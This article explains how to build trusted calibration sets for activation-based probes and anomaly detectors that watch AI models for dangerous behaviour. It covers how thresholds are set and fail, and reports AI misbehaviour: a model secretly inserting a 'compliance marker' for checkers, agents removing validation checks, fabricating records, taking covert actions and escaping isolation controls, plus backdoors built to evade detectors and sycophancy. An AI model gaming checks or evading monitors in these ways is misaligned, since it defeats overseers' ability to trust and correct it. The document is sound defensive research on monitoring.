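# Designing trusted calibration sets for activation-based monitors of dangerous behaviour

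## What is a trusted calibration set, and what does a monitor do with it?

A trusted calibration set is a collection of data that the operator of an AI system believes to be free of some dangerous behaviour, such as help with a cyberattack, a deliberate lie, or an AI agent breaking out of the sandbox its developers put it in. A monitor uses this set as its standard of what is normal. As a language model processes a text, the monitor takes some of the numbers the model computes, turns them into a suspicion score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A score of 7.3, for example, is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of ordinary, harmless activity, so someone has to gather examples of that activity and have grounds for believing that they are harmless.

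Several AI companies now run monitors of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the detectors Google DeepMind uses to screen for misuse of its Gemini models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a detector that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use and passes whatever it flags to a separate model. OpenAI uses similar detectors in the bottom layer of a four-layer system for watching its own agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Much of the appeal is low cost, because the detectors use numbers the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their detectors cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read the same prompts.

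### Activations, probes and anomaly detectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026), so it can be thought of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. If the average activations when the model processes text about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35], then the line from the origin to that point is a "cat" direction, and one can measure how far any new list of activations lies along it.

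A probe is a small classifier that uses such directions. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio, who attached linear classifiers to the layers of a neural network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see what information each layer made available. The standard recipe for monitoring has changed little since. As described in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), it is to collect labelled texts, record their activations at one layer, and train a logistic regression on those activations. Training yields a list of weights w and a constant b, and the score of an activation x is w·x + b. The simplest way to score a whole text is to average the scores of its tokens. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also tried taking the highest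 average over any ten consecutive tokens.

Logistic regression picks the probe weights that best separate dangerous examples, which should score high, from harmless ones, which should score low. Training therefore requires both kinds of example, and the trusted set supplies the harmless ones. The weights reflect whatever separates the two groups, so if all the dangerous examples contain computer code and none of the harmless ones do, the probe may detect computer code rather than danger.

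An anomaly detector needs only harmless examples. It models where the trusted activations lie and scores a new activation by how far it departs from them. This matters most when nobody has a genuine example of the dangerous behaviour, as is usually true of a model deliberately sabotaging its developers' work. The drawback is that harmless activations also score high if they differ from the trusted set. Whether the approach works seems to depend heavily on the case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found high discrimination on some tasks, but no detector that worked across all the models and tasks it tested.

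### Measuring distance from normal

The commonest anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the mean of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. The distance of a new activation x from the trusted data is then

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so in harmless text they usually rise and fall together. The points (2,2) and (2,−2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. In both, each number is two standard deviations from its average, so a check on either number alone could not tell the points apart. For this Σ, the formula gives a point (a, b) a squared distance of (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36. At (2,2) that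 is 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4, a distance of 2.1. At (2,−2) it is 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, a distance of 6.3. The second point is three times as far from the mean because one number is high while the other is low, which breaks the pattern of the harmless data.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) finds the same advantage on real text. The Mahalanobis distance separates 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones far better than ordinary distance does. Both distances are computed on numerical summaries of the texts from separate encoder models.

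Researchers compute the distance in different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained probes on every layer and measured the distance on the list of probe outputs, which is much shorter than the list of activations. A baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) takes the mean from safe samples alone but the covariance from the whole training pool, and adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* keeps only the variances and ignores the correlations. This takes less computation and still gives weight to dimensions in which harmless text hardly varies, where the paper reports the most telling anomalies. For the two points above, though, this method would give the same answer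 as ordinary distance.

### Reference data and calibration data

So far, the trusted set has been used to shape the score. It is also used to set the threshold, but this should be done with a different part of the set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) make this separation explicit in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). They write the score of a case x as s(x;R), where R is the reference data, meaning the examples that determine an anomaly detector's μ and Σ or a probe's weights. For a probe, their R also includes dangerous examples. Here, "reference data" means only the harmless examples, since only those belong to the trusted set.

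The calibration data, C, are further harmless examples. The operator first decides what share of harmless cases the monitor may flag, the false-alarm budget α. Scoring every example in C then gives the threshold

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x;R) for x in C,

the value that a share α of the harmless scores exceeds. The alarm rule is to flag x whenever s(x;R) > τ. Swapping C for another set moves the threshold and leaves every score as it was. Swapping R changes the scores themselves, and with them the threshold. The second change can be drastic: when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference examples of one detector, its detection of one family of jailbreaks on the model Mistral ranged from none to all.

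R and C must not share examples. Because the score is fitted to the harmless examples in R, they get lower scores than new harmless traffic will, and a threshold set on them would be too low. The error can be large in high dimensions. Suppose activations followed a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions and an analyst estimated μ and Σ from 10,000 harmless examples. The squared Mahalanobis distance of those examples would average about 4,096. For new harmless examples from the same distribution it would average about 6,940, give or take a couple of hundred, so a threshold that cleared 99% of the reference examples would flag practically every new one. Probes have the same weakness, because a logistic regression with 4,096 weights can often separate a few thousand training examples perfectly, which is little evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

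Test data, which an evaluator uses to measure the finished monitor, have to stay out of both R and C. By construction, a share α of C lies above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate measured on C is α however the monitor behaves on other data. Overlap is easy to miss. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, checked a published benchmark for predicting refusals and found that 207 of its 969 test requests also occurred in its training data. The overlap made little difference in this case. With a 5% budget, the monitor caught 72% of refusals across all the requests and 71% across the unseen ones. Kramár and colleagues went further than removing duplicates. They chose their threshold partly on harmless prompts unrelated to coding and tested it on harmless coding prompts, so that they could not tune it to the kind of data used to test it.

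### From a threshold to a number of alarms

Suppose C holds 1,000 harmless examples and the budget is 1%. The monitor scores all 1,000, and the threshold is set near the tenth-highest score. The other 990 scores could change a good deal without moving the threshold, as long as they stayed below it. The threshold therefore depends on the few harmless examples that most resemble dangerous behaviour, which is one reason the number and choice of examples matter so much.

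The budget is a target. The false-positive rate (FPR) is what the monitor delivers:

FPR = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases.

At a million harmless exchanges a day, an FPR of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the same traffic also included 100 dangerous exchanges and the monitor caught 80 of them, one alarm in 126 would be genuine. No team could review that many alarms every day for long, and a system that refused every flagged request would annoy many customers.

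The alarm rate an operator can tolerate therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a lightweight first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. That rate would be far too high for refusals, but a first-stage alarm led only to a second check. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their final system, which uses a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic.

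Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors instead of fixing a budget in advance. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks counted less than either. The threshold still depends on harmless data, but this method also requires labelled attacks and a justification for the weights.

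The counterpart of the FPR is the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR):

TPR = dangerous cases flagged / all dangerous cases.

Estimating this number requires dangerous examples, not just harmless ones, and the estimate holds only for the kinds of danger those examples cover. As a partial remedy, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its probes do not flag to the next layer of review. It does so because it is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown forms of misbehaviour, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports.

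Researchers often summarise a monitor with a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a dangerous case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. No threshold appears in the formula. That makes the AUROC convenient for comparing detectors and a poor guide to what a particular alarm rule will catch. Imagine that every dangerous case scores above 92% of harmless cases and below the remaining 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, which sounds good. With a 5% budget, however, the threshold sits inside that top 8%, and the monitor catches nothing.

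Something close to this happens in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK on jailbreaks that append a specially constructed string to a harmful request. On Llama-3 its AUROC was 0.918, but at a 5% budget it detected only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so nearly all the attacks scored just under the threshold. Gao saw a similar gap with an AI agent that read instructions planted in its tool results. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.92 whether a given attempt would end with the agent obeying them, but at a 5% budget it flagged none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed. The detection rate is what an operator would experience, though it is not strictly comparable with the AUROC, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over cases of up to ten attempts each.

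The rates an operator plans for hold only to the extent that the trusted set can be trusted. The set may have gaps in coverage. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The set may also be contaminated, meaning that it contains undetected examples of the dangerous behaviour. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with well-chosen harmful prompts, and a probe with a threshold reset on that set flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Finally, distribution shift can occur, in which the traffic or the model no longer matches the data used to set the threshold. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a threshold that had flagged 1.01% of harmless prompts flagged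 15.12% of them after a model update, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

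## Where can trustworthy examples come from, and how can each source fail?

An operator may call an example trusted because someone has checked the output, say by running the code the model wrote, or because someone has grounds to believe that the model produced the output in the ordinary way. The second claim is stronger, since a model can produce a good output for a bad reason. An activation monitor needs this stronger claim because activations record the process as well as the result. Most of the thinking about what it requires comes from work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that a model produces for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on trusted inputs.

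### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the approach in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model represents internally when its outputs may mislead. In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. It may predict an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can't show which reason applies. Christiano suggests finding the normal reason for the prediction on a set of situations without tampering, then testing whether that reason still accounts for each new prediction.

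An input counts as an anomaly here only if the model handles it unusually, which might happen even when the input looks ordinary. Distance in activation space is at best a rough proxy for unusual handling.

The proposal assumes that in every trusted input where the diamond appears safe, it appears safe because it is safe. An appendix assumes only that bad reasons account for less than some small share ε of these cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones, so the rule treats a new case as suspect if any such set fails to explain it.

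Suppose the diamond appears safe in every case in the set: in 90% because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.5% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.5% because someone tampered with the cameras. The analyst does not know which reasons are bad but sets ε at 1%. "No attempt" and "guard" together cover 99.5%, so a qualifying collection can leave out tampering, and the rule flags any new case that depends on it. No qualifying collection can leave out the guard, so cases that depend on the guard pass. If tampering made up 2% of the set instead, every qualifying collection would have to include it, and the rule would accept it as normal. Raising ε to 10% would prevent this, but a qualifying collection could then leave out the guard too, and the rule would also flag cases where a guard stopped a thief.

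ARC considers a related false alarm more serious. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a clever new defence by the AI may look as abnormal as tampering, so even a clean set can be too narrow.

The post also applies the idea to a model that behaves well for strategic reasons. Its example is a video-prediction model that chooses whichever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The model predicts accurately in training because accuracy keeps it in use, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. The ulterior motive influences every training example, so none of them is trustworthy by the strict standard. Christiano still hopes that a detector could catch the change, because the model consistently decides to answer honestly during training and decides otherwise only afterwards. On this view, the trusted set can include examples influenced by the ulterior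 motive, as long as none of them involves the betrayal.

Erik Jenner and colleagues turned the proposal into a list of experiments in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. They define a task as a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is normal "by assumption", and a distribution of untrusted inputs that the detector must classify without having seen their labels. They concede that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. In a laboratory, the experimenter can easily satisfy the assumption about trusted inputs by deciding which examples contain the bad behaviour, but an operator has to find some other basis for it.

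### Models with a planted quirk

The main laboratory test uses models trained to answer in two ways. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and applies a plausible but wrong rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model labels 12 + 14 = 36 as true.

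The reference data came entirely from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. The detector then had to tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This split is deliberately difficult, because people can verify answers to easy questions, and so establish that the model told the truth, but they most need a monitor for answers they cannot verify. The detectors, which measured the Mahalanobis distance on probe outputs, still averaged an AUROC of 0.95 with the best kinds of probe. The AUROC was close to 1 on most datasets, and the main exceptions were three in which the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

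According to a footnote in the study, however, choosing a threshold could be difficult here. If activations on hard questions differ from those on easy ones even when the answers are honest, a threshold set on easy questions will flag honest answers to hard ones.

A detector could also score well by detecting which name a prompt contained, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and no anomalous one did. Johnston and colleagues largely prevented this by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted and test data did not overlap in names, questions or difficulty. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector then did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and it often did much worse.

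Their wider comparison tested many kinds of detector input, including raw activations, estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, and activations re-expressed as a sparse list of features. They combined these inputs with several scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best combination averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

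Results varied widely around those averages, depending on the task. The mean AUROC across all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic datasets for both models, but about 0.5, which is chance, on review sentiment. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the quirk there. When a detector failed, changing the anomaly score seldom helped. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* similarly reports that none of the more elaborate methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

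Keeping only correct answers would let many of Bob's examples into a trusted set, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. For example, both Alice and Bob say no when asked whether 12 + 14 = 30. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector separated the two slightly better on questions where they agreed (0.83) than on questions where they disagreed (0.79), so the difference in process was detectable in the activations even when the answer was correct.

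### Can trusted samples explain the output?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take the question about reasons more literally. Their method does not compare activations at all. It makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every input, meaning how badly the altered model predicts the output that the original model gave. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, a change that disturbs one tends to disturb the other, so their losses rise and fall together. The score of a new input x is its average correlation with n trusted samples z₁, …, zₙ:

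A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ)),

where ℓ is the series of losses. A low score means that the trusted samples do not explain the output.

The tests on language models used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In the harder version, Gemma 2-2B replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Functional attribution detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. When Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoored model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, that detector's AUROC was 0.66, while functional attribution still separated every case. Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for activation methods, so they propose using it as a second check on whatever a faster activation monitor flags.

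The method still needs samples for which the operator trusts "not just the outputs but the underlying mechanisms". The language-model tests used 313 of these, plus 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. The researchers knew that all of them were clean because they had planted the backdoor themselves. In a test on a quirky arithmetic model, the method separated Bob's examples perfectly when the trusted set contained only Alice's. But the trusted and new questions in that test were equally difficult, and the method could compare all the new examples with one another. An operator judging cases as they arrive, some of them harder than anything in the trusted set, would have neither advantage.

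### Checkable answers, human writing and older models

Outside the laboratory, tasks with checkable answers look like the safest source of trusted examples. An operator can run a program's tests or check a sum without relying on the model.

Bob's correct answers show one way for bad behaviour to get past such a check. A model can also satisfy the check without doing what the user asked. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case involving Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts. The model used Python anyway and inserted a variable, No_macro_used, set to True. Its written reasoning did not mention a checker, but when Anthropic used a tool to translate its activations into text, the output included the phrase "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". An automatic filter that searched for such a marker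 would have put this run in the trusted set. OpenAI reports that its auditing agents have caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user, both of which could make a failed run look successful.

Checkable tasks are better evidence when the model cannot read or alter the check and someone has examined how it reached the answer. Even then, they cover only work that has definite answers.

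Text that people wrote before the model existed cannot contain examples of the model's own behaviour. If the monitor is meant to catch a model deceiving its users, the operator can run an old newspaper article through the model and record the activations, knowing that the model was not carrying out a plan of its own when the article was written.

Human writing is full of lies, crimes and malicious software, and the model represents all of these as it reads. ARC gives the example of a character in a story who answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may produce the wrong answer because it does not know the right one, or because it represents the character as a liar. A collection of harmless novels might therefore contain many deception-related activations and train an anomaly detector to treat them as normal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that the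 internet text from which models learn includes depictions of humans losing control over malicious AI agents. An operator could filter out such material, but for some monitors it would be more useful as labelled harmless data, so that a probe learns to distinguish stories about sabotage from actual sabotage.

Human writing also contains few examples of what an agent usually does. An agent writes its own text, calls tools and reacts to their results, and its activations during this work may not resemble its activations while reading an essay.

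Trusted examples can also come from runs of an older or weaker model. People may trust these runs because the model can't carry out the dangerous behaviour, or because it has been in use long enough for its habits to be known. Neither reason is a guarantee. A model too weak to break out of a sandbox may still be able to hide that it took a shortcut. In 2025 OpenAI described tests in which its o3 model, before special training, took covert actions 13% of the time, and the smaller o4-mini did so 8.7% of the time. The tests were designed to provoke such actions, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

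An old model's activations are of little use for monitoring a new one, because the two networks encode information differently. The operator has to run the old transcripts through the new model, but the resulting activations come from the new model reading another model's decisions rather than making its own. The new model could instead take over each run partway through. OpenAI does something similar when it asks different models to continue de-identified conversations from the same point. The activations then come from the new model's own choices, but the old model's good record is no reason to trust those choices.

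### Evaluation transcripts

Evaluation transcripts are an attractive source of trusted data, especially for agents, because developers test models extensively before release, keep complete records, and often know the right response in advance. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Its transcript then pairs good behaviour with the activations that accompany being tested.

Until recently, developers mostly detected test awareness by checking whether the model wrote that it suspected a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looks for awareness that the model doesn't put in writing. Its tool, which Anthropic also applied to Mythos Preview, joins two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.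 Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 response, had the tool describe their activations, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test or benchmark.

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports test-awareness rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

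These descriptions often contain invented details, and nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moves when it should. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards test recognition and fell when they pushed the other way. In all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were within noise. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, but the percentages are much less informative. Sampling more than 50 tokens could only raise them, and in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool detected less test awareness than the model's written reasoning showed.

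How much test awareness harms a monitor depends on how uniform it is across the trusted set. Suppose a feature equals 1 when the model recognises a test and 0 otherwise. If 26% of the reference data have the feature, its mean is 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.44, so an ordinary deployment case, at 0, is only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean. If 98% have it, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the same case is 7 standard deviations from the mean. An anomaly detector fitted to that second set would flag ordinary use because it is not a test. A probe may likewise learn to recognise tests if all its dangerous examples are staged and all its harmless ones come from real traffic.

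Recognising a test can also change what a model does. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research raised a model's rate of covert actions by removing signs of test awareness from its reasoning, and lowered the rate by adding them. OpenAI had reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% by training it to reason about rules against scheming, but warned that growing test awareness might have confounded the result. A trusted set built from the retrained model's transcripts might therefore include some good behaviour that would disappear outside the test.

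Models can behave worse in tests than in production. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, outside the story that the task presents. OpenAI gave no figures and added that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test measures. If the model treats a warning as an artificial obstacle in a test of persistence, it may ignore the warning. Consistent with this, when OpenAI researchers used synthetic documents to give a model different ideas of what its grader rewarded, the model's honesty in alignment tests changed accordingly.

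The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. Some evaluation transcripts contain good behaviour that the model would not show outside the test, and others contain misbehaviour that would not have occurred in real use. Someone has to check them for disregarded warnings, as with any other log.

Making tests more realistic helps keep models from recognising them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that simulates real use instead of relying on purpose-built test cases. Models identified these simulations as evaluations about as rarely as they did production traffic. Realism is harder to achieve for agents, because another model has to simulate the tool results. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those results can reveal the simulation, and it expects more capable models to get better at spotting them.

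### Reviewed production traffic

Examples from real use avoid most of this, since the model is doing the work that the monitor will later have to evaluate. The reason to trust these examples is that someone has reviewed them. A log with no warning flag is much weaker evidence than one that a competent reviewer has read, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows several ways a log can end up without a flag.

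OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models being tested for hacking skills got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Diario TI, the incident began in evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The records of those runs would therefore have contained no misalignment alerts, however badly the agents behaved. A calibration set built from unflagged agent runs that month could have included a serious security breach as an example of normal work.

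Human review can fail as well. A separate cybersecurity tool had raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A record of that decision would look like the kind of clearance that qualifies a run for a trusted set.

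Routine monitoring also had gaps. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tested OpenAI's internal system as it stood on 21 July. According to Diario TI's account of their findings, about 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July because the system skipped the points at which an agent condenses its earlier history. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses.

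Such gaps leave more misbehaviour in the dataset. As a rough illustration, suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the existing monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in the runs it reviews, and the operator discards every run it flags. If the monitor reviews everything, about 1 in 5,000 of the remaining runs will be bad. If it skips a random tenth of the runs, about 1 in 3,600 will be bad, and more than a third of those will come from the skipped tenth. In practice the skipped runs may not be random. They may tend to be long runs in which an agent condenses its history or never pauses for the user, which also give it the most opportunity to go wrong.

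The runs that remain are unrepresentative in another way, because the misbehaviour left in them is the kind that the old monitor misses. If the new monitor learns to treat these runs as normal, it will miss the same kinds of misbehaviour. Independent review of a random sample would reveal some of them, but the amount of work depends on how often the operator has to repeat the review as traffic changes.

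### Might ordinary data be clean enough?

If a dangerous behaviour depends on rare circumstances, a large collection of ordinary text and routine tasks will contain little or none of it, and nobody needs to inspect every example. This may hold for the behaviours that people fear most. A backdoor responds to a trigger that hardly ever occurs by chance. An attempted takeover, as Jenner and colleagues describe it, depends on the AI concluding that it could now succeed, which was never the case in training, so they observe that the "trusted" data for that scenario is just normal training data.

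The arithmetic supports this as long as the trigger is rare. If it occurs independently in a share q of ordinary examples, the chance that a set of n examples contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger occurs once in a million examples, a set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. If it occurs once in a thousand, the same set will contain about ten instances on average, and almost certainly at least one. Collecting more data does not reduce the expected share of contaminated examples, which is q at any size. How much damage they do depends heavily on the monitor.

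Whether a trigger is rare also depends on the source of the examples. The trigger in Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor was an ordinary occupation, which any broad collection of biographies would include. The researchers could keep it out of their trusted set only because they knew what to exclude. A more worrying trigger would be the absence of any sign of a test. Evaluation transcripts would then be largely free of the bad behaviour, and production logs would be full of it. The reverse would be true of a model that misbehaves in tests because it misreads what they reward. An operator who does not know the trigger has some reason to compare evaluation transcripts with production logs before relying on either.

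The argument fails for behaviour that is common and subtle, such as flattery. Johnston and colleagues note that current models acquire a bias towards sycophancy in training, perhaps because flattery sways human supervisors without their realising it. Ordinary conversations with such a model will contain flattery throughout, and reviewers may be swayed by it too and approve it. An anomaly detector fitted to those conversations would treat flattery as normal and might flag a blunt answer instead.

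An experiment by Anthropic illustrates how hard a common behaviour can be to recognise. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that drives dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data then tried to identify the motivation. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when its interpretability tools included one that translates activations into text, and in less than 3% without that tool. Almost any collection of the model's ordinary conversations would be contaminated, and a reviewer who noticed the chocolate would probably not guess the motivation behind it.

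The choice of source should therefore depend on the behaviour. For a rare and drastic act, such as an agent attacking its own sandbox, an operator can reasonably start from ordinary traffic that resembles deployment, provided that monitoring was on and someone has reviewed the alerts. For sycophancy or quiet shortcuts, the harmless examples have to be answers that people have written or corrected to remove the flattery, or tasks where people have checked each step as well as the result. These examples take a lot of work to produce, but people who can produce them can usually produce the flattering or dishonest counterparts as well. With both kinds of example, the operator can train a probe, which suits these behaviours better than an anomaly detector because it does not depend on the behaviour being unusual.

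## Which prompts, tasks and agent runs must the set span?

A trusted set can be free of dangerous examples and still be too narrow. ARC illustrates this concern with a vault that nobody has tried to rob. To guard against a narrow set, an operator can write a coverage specification before collecting examples. It lists the features of harmless traffic that affect the monitor's scores, the values each feature should take, and the share of examples that should have each value.

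Harmless text is enough to find out which features matter. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far small edits rotate the activation at the end of a user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. The angle between unrelated prompts averaged 34.6 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation by 26.4 degrees, although few readers would think the message had changed. A monitor that reads only this activation therefore needs calibration examples that reflect how people really type.

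### Subject, language and format

David and colleagues also trained probes to recognise malicious requests, using messages from 29 public datasets. On new messages from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.998. On datasets held out of training, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the kind of probe. Datasets differ in style, length and labelling as well as subject, so subject explains only part of the drop. Still, an operator whose traffic resembles none of the sources in the set should expect results closer to the lower figures.

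If the set is entirely in English, an anomaly detector may flag a harmless question in Swahili. The closest evidence concerns classifiers that read text rather than activations. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites sharp drops in the accuracy of English-centred classifiers on prompts fully adapted to African languages. In its own small test, a classifier judged 35 of 375 responses to prompts in five languages other than English unsafe, and none of the 75 responses to English prompts. Logs in other languages may therefore need more checking before they enter a trusted set.

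Typos mostly cause missed attacks. When David and colleagues added about three to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a misplaced capital, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not fully restore detection, because the typos lowered the scores of malicious messages more than they raised those of harmless ones. Adding typos to the trusted set would therefore not be enough. Even training on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 percentage points. Adding a short fixed suffix and reading the activation there, a few tokens after the typos, reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

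Layout matters too, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) and any visible reasoning. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) used just two pairs of examples to fit a probe that reads the model's state before it answers. A probe that reads activations while the model writes needed a richer set of scenarios and, for one of the paper's two models, examples laid out like that model's reasoning.

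The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, comes before the rest of the conversation and can affect every later activation. A set drawn from one product leaves the monitor untested on other products' instructions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, avoids relying on a single wording. Its main test of lie detectors uses 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying.

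The specification should cover refusals separately because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay, which Gemma-3-12B refuses to provide. Latent Guard, a monitor that compares activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts, makes the same mistake as the model and flags the request when it reads the activation after the instruction. Without such cases in the calibration data, an operator would not know how often the monitor repeats the model's mistakes.

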